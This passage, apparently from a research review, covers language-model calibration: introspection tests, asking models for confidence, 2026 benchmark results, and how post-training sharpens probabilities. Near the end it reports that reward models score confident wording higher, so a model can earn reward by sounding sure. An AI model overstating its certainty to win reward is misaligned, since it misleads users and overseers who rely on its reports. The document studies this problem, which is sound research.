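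In the other kind of experiment, researchers add a vector for some concept to the hidden states and ask the model whether it notices anything. Singh and colleagues also included trials in which they manipulated the prompt instead of adding a vector. Three open models could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial, so their earlier success may have come from detecting something unusual in either the prompt or the hidden states.

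These experiments concern labels and vectors taken from hidden states, not the correctness of answers, so they don't refute the evidence on confidence. They do show that a test of self-knowledge can easily end up measuring how well a model reads its input. Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model uses its own hidden states even to classify the mood of a review, but they reserve the word "introspection" for a separate process that takes another of the model's computations as its subject.

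By that standard, none of the evidence on confidence shows introspection, but privileged access has better support. When Kumaran and colleagues copied one hidden state between prompts, Gemma's stated confidence changed while the text stayed the same, so an observer who read only the text could not have predicted the change. This shows access to an internal signal, though that signal might still mostly reflect the question's difficulty. The evidence therefore still supports self-knowledge about a model's own answers, since networks can predict how much those answers will vary, even on unfamiliar subjects. Their ability to predict whether the answers are true carries over much less. It is most reliable on questions close to those in the graded training data, where an outside observer could learn much of it from the same grades.

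## Confidence obtained by asking the model

Users can ask a language model how sure it is without access to its hidden states, which most of them don't have. The confidence can be a number, a phrase or, for P(True), the probability of a single token. It is usually somewhat related to whether the answer is right, but it tends to be too high and changes with the wording of the request.

### Ways to ask

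These prompts illustrate the common methods. Each follows the question "Who was the third president of the United States?"

| Method | Prompt | What counts as the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Proposed answer: Thomas Jefferson. Is this answer (A) True or (B) False? | The probability of "(A)" |
| P(True) with samples | Some ideas: Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson, Washington. Possible answer: Monroe. Is this (A) True or (B) False? | The probability of "(A)" |
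| Stated percentage | Give your best guess and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is right. | The number |
| Several guesses | Give your four best guesses and the probability that each is right. | The highest of the four numbers |
| Verbal hedge | Give your best guess and pick a phrase for how likely it is to be right, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". | A number that the researcher assigns to the phrase |
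| Percentage before answering | With what confidence could you answer this question? | The number |

A verbal hedge such as "likely" has to be converted to a probability before its calibration can be measured. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of doing this in *Just Ask for Calibration*. One used the probabilities that 123 people assigned to each phrase in a survey. The other used the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions, so if 70% of its "likely" answers were right, "likely" counted as 0.70.

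A model asked for its confidence before it answers can only assess the question, as with P(IK). Kadavath and colleagues considered training their models to write P(IK) as a percentage in steps of ten. They hoped that solved examples in the prompt would help P(IK) generalize to new tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they read the number from the hidden state instead.

Calibration can also depend on whether the model is asked for its confidence along with the answer or afterwards. ChatGPT's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.068 when Tian and colleagues asked for a guess and its probability in one reply, and 0.131 when they asked for the probability in a second message.

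### P(True) for a model's own answers

Kadavath and colleagues asked base models to judge whether their own sampled answers were correct, on tasks covering trivia, arithmetic, missing words, word problems and Python functions. With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gave to its answer being correct, was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated, though it still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. With 20 solved examples, it became reasonably calibrated. AUROC improved much less, so the examples mainly corrected the scale of P(True). One reason may be that the graded answers show roughly how often answers on that task are right.

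Models have trouble judging their own mistakes because these tend to be answers they find plausible. When models judged each other's samples, models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily if the samples came from a smaller model. Self-evaluation was still useful, since answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

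The researchers then showed the model five of its samples before asking about one of them. This clearly improved its judgements of short answers but helped less with word problems and code. Combining 20 solved examples with five samples gave the best Brier scores on every task.

The samples probably help because they show the model how much its answers vary. In the prompt about the third president, Monroe appears once and Jefferson twice, which counts against Monroe. If so, P(True) depends partly on how consistent the samples are, and showing them should help little when all five repeat the same error.

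### Training a model to state its confidence

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gave the first demonstration of a model writing calibrated confidence in its own answers. GPT-3 was fine-tuned to solve elementary mathematics problems and follow each answer with a confidence such as "61%". The table gives the errors in its confidence on two kinds of problem that differed from the training problems. The third measure resembles P(True), but with fine-tuning. The last is always the model's average accuracy on the training tasks.

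| Confidence measure | Brier, several right answers | ECE, several right answers | Brier, multiplication and division | ECE, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

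Stated numbers did best by a wide margin on problems with several right answers, where a model divides its probability among them. They did worst on multiplication and division, where their Brier score was slightly worse than the constant baseline's and their ECE was more than twice as large. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* therefore supports the claim that stated numbers are moderately calibrated on new problems, but not that they are generally better than token probabilities.

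Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 could not have been copying human expressions of uncertainty, because the problems it finds hard differ from those people find hard. They also found that neither its token probabilities nor simple cues, such as the size of the integers, could explain its stated confidence. But GPT-3 had learned to state its confidence from its own graded results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to state useful confidence, not what its stated confidence means without such training.

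### Better than sampling, but still overconfident

Tian and colleagues asked five instruct models for their confidence without any such training. Many of the models did not return token probabilities, so the researchers estimated an answer's probability as its share of ten samples, grouped by meaning. They found that stated confidence often halves ECE compared with these sample-based estimates. The table gives ECE on SciQ, a set of science questions.

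| Model | Share of samples | One guess with a number | Four guesses with numbers | Phrase, survey values | Phrase, fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.166 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.148 | 0.028 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.253 | 0.089 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.238 | 0.049 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.019 |

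On these questions, a single stated number was little better than sampling, and for both Claude models it was worse. Asking for four guesses lowered ECE in every model. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The extra guesses may also help because the probabilities of four different answers should add up to no more than 1, which leaves less for the first guess. The fitted phrases also did well, but they had the advantage of being fitted to graded answers.

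On TriviaQA, a single stated confidence number was enough to lower ChatGPT's ECE from 0.140 to 0.068 and GPT-4's from 0.078 to 0.024. With ChatGPT, P(True) without solved examples, also estimated by sampling, did slightly worse than the share of samples on all three question sets.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. When simply asked to state their confidence as a percentage, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna had average ECEs above 0.377, and the percentages were also poor predictors of which answers were wrong.

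Both papers can be right because one makes a relative claim and the other an absolute one. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than sampling and still be far too high. Tian and colleagues' own results include both situations. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.445 with sampling to 0.350 with a stated number, which is an improvement but still a very large error. (Their definition of ECE mentions squared gaps, so the values may not be exactly comparable with those of Xiong and colleagues.)

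The prompts also differ. Many of Tian and colleagues' largest improvements came from asking for several guesses, whereas Xiong and colleagues found severe overconfidence with the plain request. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues also found that asking for several guesses reduced calibration error, so the two papers agree that it helps.

Kim and Kang note that Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples more reliable than stated confidence, the reverse of Tian and colleagues' main result. The choice of questions and metric can produce such a reversal. After Tian and colleagues rescaled both measures, sampling had a better Brier score than a single stated number in four of the five models on TriviaQA, but the stated number had the better score in all five on TruthfulQA.

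Small open models are still overconfident. *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports ECEs of about 0.27 for versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which reinforcement learning reduced to about 0.08.

### Frontier models in 2026

To test the stated confidence of 15 leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private. The questions fall into four equal groups:

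- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole and turns the mug over;
- calculations in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong option;
- exact words from well-known texts, such as the fifth word of a particular Harry Potter chapter;
- facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

The prompt requested a letter and a confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and defined 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess. Each model answered every question three times. The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracy column, is the Brier score a model would get if it always gave its average accuracy as its confidence.

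| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 |
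| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
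| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline. The last five models in the table do worse, even though they get more than twice as many answers right as a random guesser.

Brier scores depend on how often a model is right, so a fairer baseline is a constant confidence equal to the model's own accuracy. The stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores slightly better than this baseline, that of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the same, and that of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scores worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the best Brier score, but Opus 4.6 improves on its baseline by 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 28%, so Gemini's score owes more to its accuracy.

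The confidence stated by the best of these models is thus much more useful than the results from 2023 would suggest. A recent model can still score badly, since the worst one belongs to the same Gemini generation as one of the two best. Many models were even underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they stated 25% but guessed right more often. The test had 200 questions of four unusual kinds, so the exact ranking may not carry over to other subjects. The human score comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

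### How the instruction can reverse a comparison

Whether stated confidence or token probability appears to rank answers better can depend on the prompt researchers use when they measure token probability. In Kim and Kang's experiment with fixed answers, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. The length-corrected token score had an average of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence therefore ranked answers better than the token score under the first prompt but worse under the second.

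Kim and Kang changed the prompt step by step to find which part mattered. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence minus that of the token score.

| Text before the answer | Difference in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Bare question | +0.134 |
| Same question, with the label "Answer:" moved into the model's reply | +0.153 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | −0.019 |
| The full request for a guess and its probability | −0.055 |

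Most of the change came from adding an instruction to answer briefly, which does not mention confidence. Without it, a chat model could begin its reply in many ways, so the probability of a short answer reflects the model's style more than its knowledge.

The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 model and question-set combinations by AUROC, and also in 8 by ECE, counting only changes that the statistical intervals support. The ECE outcome depends on accuracy because the token scores were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high after the full prompt. The full prompt therefore tended to help where models were usually right and never helped where they were usually wrong. When the models could see the options and answered with a letter, the better measure by AUROC never changed.

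This may explain some of the contradictions in earlier work. For example, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities, but also cites studies that generally find the reverse. This explanation can't account for Tian and colleagues' result, because they sampled answers instead of scoring a fixed one.

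### Round, high numbers

Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly stated confidence values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports a more extreme case. When asked for its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option test, Gemma 4 31B gave 100 in more than 98% of its responses. In *Confidence Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's numbers were either near 25, the value the prompt assigned to a random guess, or between 80 and 100.

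Clustering stated confidences on a few values harms discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. It states 95% for 54 of the right answers and 32 of the wrong ones, and 80% for the other 14 answers. Its ECE is 0.33, and a developer with graded answers could remove that error by reading 95% as 63% and 80% as 43%. But in 74% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, both have the same stated confidence, and AUROC is only 0.55. Rescaling can't break these ties, even though the model's internal signals may have differed between the tied answers.

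A different scale can recover some of the lost information. When Kumaran instead asked Gemma 4 to choose among ten labelled levels of confidence on MMLU-Pro, its choices helped predict whether it would later keep an answer. The near-constant 100 therefore came from the number format, not from the lack of a confidence signal in the network.

### Reading a signal or imitating people

People also tend to give round, high numbers. Xiong and colleagues point out that similar patterns occur in training text and suggest that models may be imitating how people express confidence. A stated number could instead reflect something the network has computed about its answer.

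If a model's stated confidence only imitates how people express confidence, it should depend on the type of question and the phrasing, not on any assessment of the particular answer, and it should cluster around the same numbers people use. If it reflects internal evidence of correctness, it should be lower for a wrong answer than for a right answer to the same question, and changing that evidence inside the network should change the stated confidence even when the text stays the same.

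Clustering is consistent with both views, since a model could read an internal signal and then express it on a scale learned from people. Other evidence for imitation comes from adding phrases such as "I'm sure" or "Wikipedia says" to prompts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which such phrases changed accuracy by more than 80%, and expressions of high certainty lowered it. The survey interprets this as a sign that models' confidence scores mimic language use in training data. The study is only indirect evidence about where a stated confidence score comes from, because it tested how the phrases affect answers.

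Kim and Kang tested more directly whether a model's stated confidence depends on the answer. They put an answer of their choice into the model's reply and let it write only the probability. The reference answer received 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. The two answers received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. On TriviaQA, replacing a correct answer with a more common form of the same answer raised confidence by 0.114, so familiar wording could affect confidence more than correctness does.

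The models did not ignore the answer, however. When the supplied answer belonged to another question, confidence averaged only 0.183. They also gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answers, although the prompt did not identify the source. (A chat format that marks an answer as the model's own can raise confidence too, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.)

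The hidden states give stronger evidence against pure imitation. Kumaran and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 27B, the hidden state at the line break after an answer carries a confidence signal, and copying it from one question to another changes the stated confidence. To trace the signal's origin, they replaced the hidden states of the answer's tokens with averages. Stated confidence fell to the lowest level, and restoring the line break's hidden state partly brought it back. Altering the hidden state just before the answer, which produces the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence.

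The network therefore seems to assess the finished answer, store the result at the line break and retrieve it when asked for a confidence rating. Blocking experiments support this order. Information moves from the answer to the line break in layers 22 to 28, then to the rating in layers 30 to 36. The line break played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and also in Gemma on mathematics and MMLU questions.

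These experiments show that a model's stated confidence draws on an internal signal, but not that the signal represents correctness. In Gemma's trivia answers, stated confidence and token probability predicted correctness about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. But when Kumaran and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would later call wrong (AUROC 0.737), while token probability did no better than chance. Stated confidence was therefore closer to the model's own assessment of its answers than token probability was.

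Kumaran tested this difference in two stages. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence, then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In four instruct models, confidence on the ten-level scale predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For the probabilities of the answer options, the median difference was 0.02. The pattern for stated confidence also appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset.

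Such a gap could arise if a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence falls below some cutoff, because confidence would then predict withholding very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence the part that option probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model withheld an answer in all eight combinations of instruct model and dataset, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) similarly found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in four models beyond what option probabilities could, even though it was worse at predicting correctness.

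Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. In Gemma 4, two probes were applied just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to choose. One predicted whether the model would later commit to the answer or withhold it, with an AUROC of 0.94, while the other predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the hidden state. Shifting the hidden states toward low confidence, along a direction specific to stated confidence, made the model withhold more answers.

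This evidence does not fully separate readiness to commit from a mistaken belief that the answer is right. A model that misjudges an answer in the same way at both stages will state high confidence and then keep the answer. The error would be unrelated to correctness but still predict the choice, which is the pattern Kumaran found. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. On either reading, high stated confidence is better evidence that the model will keep its answer than that the answer is right.

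### Whether the words match the model's uncertainty

A statement of confidence is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is correct. If half of a model's sampled answers name one city and half name another, a faithful reply would hedge. Yona and colleagues study this kind of faithfulness in the 2024 paper *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* concludes from earlier work that models typically fail to express their uncertainty faithfully, and often use decisive words when they are unsure.

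A model's stated confidence can be calibrated without being faithful to its internal uncertainty. A model that has learned to write 60% on a difficult topic may be right about 60% of the time on that topic, but the number is not faithful if its sampled answers all agree.

Two interpretability studies suggest how the mismatch arises. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained linear probes to predict either correctness or the share of 50 samples that were correct, and used separate directions to raise or lower stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* summarizes their result as showing that a linear probe can read both accuracy and stated confidence, but from perpendicular directions. The network's internal evidence about accuracy can therefore change without changing the confidence it states.

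*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B is assertive by default and hedges when certain internal features override that default. Changing those features also affected the numerical confidence it reported and its refusals to answer, so the three depend partly on the same features. The model was overconfident in all three, most of all in its numerical confidence. A model that works this way would sound sure whenever the uncertainty features were too weak, even if other parts of the network contained evidence against the answer.

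Nearly all of this evidence comes from instruct models. Kumaran suggests that post-training may reward confidence signals that regulate caution and style without tying those signals closely to correctness, but the experiments did not test this.

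## How post-training changes calibration

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU and sorted the probabilities of all four answer letters into bins. The ECE rose from 0.007, which is close to perfect, to 0.074 after post-training.

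Post-training did not reduce GPT-4's knowledge. The base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and the post-trained version did much better on TruthfulQA.

Averaging over all four letters makes overconfidence look smaller, so GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 may understate how overconfident it was in its chosen answers. Suppose a model is right on 85% of its questions and always gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.99. The ECE of its chosen answers is 0.14. Over all four letters it is only 0.07, because the other three letters each get a probability near zero and are each right 5% of the time, a gap of about 0.05. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) report that Tulu, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, had an ECE of 0.195 for the chosen letters and 0.095 over all letters. If GPT-4's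 errors were of the same kind, its chosen answers were overconfident by about 0.15.

OpenAI did not describe its training in any detail, so the plots show the total effect of post-training but not which part caused it.

### Before and after in open models

Developers of open models often release the base version too, so outsiders can repeat the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this on MMLU. They tested each instruct model twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once in its own chat format, which wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. This let them separate the effect of training from that of the format. The table gives the ECE of the letter probabilities.

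| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, training raised ECE from 0.062 to 0.193, and the chat format raised it further to 0.220, so training accounts for about five sixths of the increase. The instruct models were less well calibrated even though their accuracy was higher (73%, up from 68%).

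Post-training damages calibration much more in some models than in others. Gemma 3 4B got 58% right in its chat format and had an ECE of 0.42, which is what it would have if it put nearly all its probability on one letter every time. The paper describes its ECE as covering all four letters, but a value this high fits an ECE for the chosen letter better, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE changed by only 0.05. Xiao and colleagues left the official Llama 3.1 8B out of their experiments because it was decently calibrated in their tests, and used Tulu as a harder case. Both models come from Meta's Llama 3.1, so the training recipe seems to matter a lot.

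### Which stage does the damage

Zhu and colleagues attribute worse calibration to supervised instruction fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one of two datasets for three passes through the data. Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, and the researchers used 11,000 instruction-response pairs from it. They cut the datasets to the same size to compare them, then measured calibration on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia sentences and MMLU.

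Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. OpenAssistant did less harm, and it improved calibration on MMLU after one epoch, though later epochs made it worse. With a small LoRA adapter trained instead of the whole network, calibration worsened very little from epoch to epoch, often by around 0.001. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca is more harmful because its responses are less varied, and their plots of the two datasets show Alpaca's responses in tighter clusters.

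Reinforcement learning on the Alpaca-trained model did not noticeably worsen its calibration, even after three epochs. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses.

Two other comparisons suggest that the later stages of post-training worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested one Mistral line, in which the supervised version was better calibrated than the DPO version. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. The table gives averages over seven question sets. Confidence is the probability of the chosen label on four of them and a version of P(True) on the other three.

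| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Differences in training data explain much of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues trained on the same seven tasks that they tested, including examples of judging answers, so their supervised model learned how often answers on those tasks are right. Alpaca, by contrast, is unrelated to MMLU. Cross-entropy rewards calibration only on text like the training data, and only while the loss on new examples keeps falling. Three epochs on a small, repetitive dataset can easily make that loss stop falling, and the steady worsening of calibration from epoch to epoch suggests that this happened.

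Vicuna also suggests that supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration on its own. Xiao and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.142 for the 7-billion-parameter version. They list it as an RLHF model, but its developers made it by supervised fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT.

The starting points differ too. Zhu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model that supervised training had already made overconfident, and a model that gives most of its answers a confidence of 0.95 has little room to become more overconfident. They also used LoRA at this stage, and LoRA had limited the damage in their supervised experiments. Their result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. The same caution applies to the GRPO and DPO rows above, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning before Xie and colleagues used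 it.

ECE can make results harder to interpret because it depends on accuracy. Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, yet both lowered ECE. With GRPO, ECE fell by 0.028 and accuracy rose by 0.024, so the model may have been right more often at the same confidence.

The answer format probably isn't the cause. Supervised training gave the lowest ECE on all seven of Xie and colleagues' question sets, both where the model chose a label and where it judged its own answer. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern across their three tasks.

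So neither side has shown that one stage of post-training is generally responsible for worse calibration. Supervised fine-tuning can preserve or improve calibration if its data resemble the questions, but it harms calibration if the data are narrow and the training is long. Preference training may also harm a model that is still well calibrated, and the cleanest evidence for this is the single Mistral comparison.

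### How maximizing reward sharpens probabilities

There is a mathematical reason to expect harm from reinforcement learning. In RLHF, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for answer $a$, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$.

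Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If $p$ is the new probability of A, the objective is

$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B - \beta\left[p \ln\frac{p}{0.6} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.4}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

Training adds the reward gap, divided by the penalty weight $\beta$, to the log odds. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds of A are multiplied by $e^2$, or 7.39. They rise from 1.5 to 11.1, so the probabilities of A and B become 0.92 and 0.08.

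With more than two answers, the same calculation gives $\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$. DPO solves this formula for the reward, which gives $r(a) = \beta \ln(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ plus a constant that cancels when two responses are compared. It then fits the model to preferences directly.

Whether the sharper probabilities are overconfident depends on which answers the reward favours. Suppose the starting model is calibrated and gives these same probabilities on 100 questions, so that A, the likelier answer, is right on 60 of them. If the reward favours A by 1 on every question, confidence rises to 0.92 while accuracy stays at 60%, so the model becomes overconfident by 0.32. If the reward instead favours the right answer by 1 on every question, and the model can learn which answer is right, its top answer becomes right on all 100 questions with an average probability of 0.88, so the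 model becomes underconfident.

New questions usually fall between these cases. If a model can't distinguish the questions where A is wrong, it can only learn the average rewards, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. This gap of 0.2 raises the model's probability for A to 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and to 0.99 when $\beta$ is 0.05, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Even a perfectly accurate reward can therefore produce overconfidence, which becomes severe when the penalty is weak.

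When the model sampled A 60% of the time, a single reply was right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Now that it samples A 99% of the time, a single reply is right almost 60% of the time. Post-training can therefore raise accuracy on single replies without adding any knowledge, by making the model give its best guess almost every time, even though this worsens calibration.

Xie and colleagues describe a variant in which the probabilities do not settle at such a point. PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF) and GRPO limit how far each update can move the model from its previous version. Without a further penalty for moving away from the original model, these small steps accumulate. If each update multiplies the odds of A by 1.1, then 50 updates raise them from 1.5 to about 176, a probability of 0.994.

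Qwen3-4B-Instruct seems to have gone most of the way to giving only extreme confidence scores. Xie and colleagues had it answer TriviaQA questions and used its P(True) to decide when to look up more information. P(True) was below 0.1 for 25% of the questions and above 0.9 for about 69%, so raising the cutoff for lookups from 0.1 to 0.9 would add lookups for only about 6% of the questions. The model answered 54% of the questions correctly, so at least a fifth of the answers with a score above 0.9 were wrong. The scores still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. The pattern fits the theory, but Xie and colleagues did not have a version of the model from before reinforcement learning to compare it with.

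### Preference collapse

Preference training can also exaggerate the preferences it learns from. A reward model is normally trained so that $\sigma$ of the difference between two rewards predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. A reward gap of 1 in A's favor means that about 73% of people would choose A. In the example above, a model trained with this reward gives A a probability of 92%. Even if it had started at 50%, it would end at 88%.

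Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse: the model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. DPO data can push in the same direction, because they often contain only one judgement per pair. For the pair $(y_w, y_l)$, where someone preferred $y_w$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

The loss on this pair keeps falling as the gap between the responses grows, so training on it will push the model past 73% unless conflicting pairs counteract it or training ends first.

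A preference label also doesn't specify what absolute probability either response should have. Xie and colleagues make this point when they contrast DPO with supervised training. Both maximize a likelihood, but DPO maximizes the likelihood of the preferences, so a model can fit them perfectly while its answers are badly miscalibrated.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the habit carries over to exams, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. The table gives the ECE of the chosen letter for the three DPO models they tested. The mixed set combines MMLU, medical entrance exams and elementary science, and ARC-Challenge contains harder school science questions.

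| Model | Accuracy, mixed set | ECE, mixed set | ECE, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 62% | 0.195 | 0.121 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 0.201 | 0.132 |

The numbers show that these models are overconfident, but not how common the problem is, because Xiao and colleagues chose models that were notably poorly calibrated. It is plausible that preferences between long responses carry over to confidence in an answer letter, since the same weights produce both, but these results don't test that.

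### Reward models that favour confident wording

A model's stated confidence can change for a different reason. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses from RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. They drew the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

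When two responses differed only in their stated confidence, the reward models consistently scored the more confident one higher, whether the responses were good or bad. When the researchers gave the bad response high confidence and the good one low confidence, the reward models scored the bad response higher far more often than before. A DPO model, whose probabilities imply a reward, showed the same bias.

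Preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the bias probably comes from something more general, such as a preference for an assured tone. A model trained to maximize such a reward could score higher by sounding sure.

Leng and colleagues write that PPO worsens the calibration of stated confidence, but in their main results for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell on four of the six question sets when the model answered directly, and accuracy rose on all four. Adding accuracy to ECE separates changes in stated confidence from changes in accuracy, because the sum equals the average stated confidence if all the calibration error is overconfidence. The table gives this sum for three versions of the model.

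| Question set | Supervised only | PPO | PPO with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
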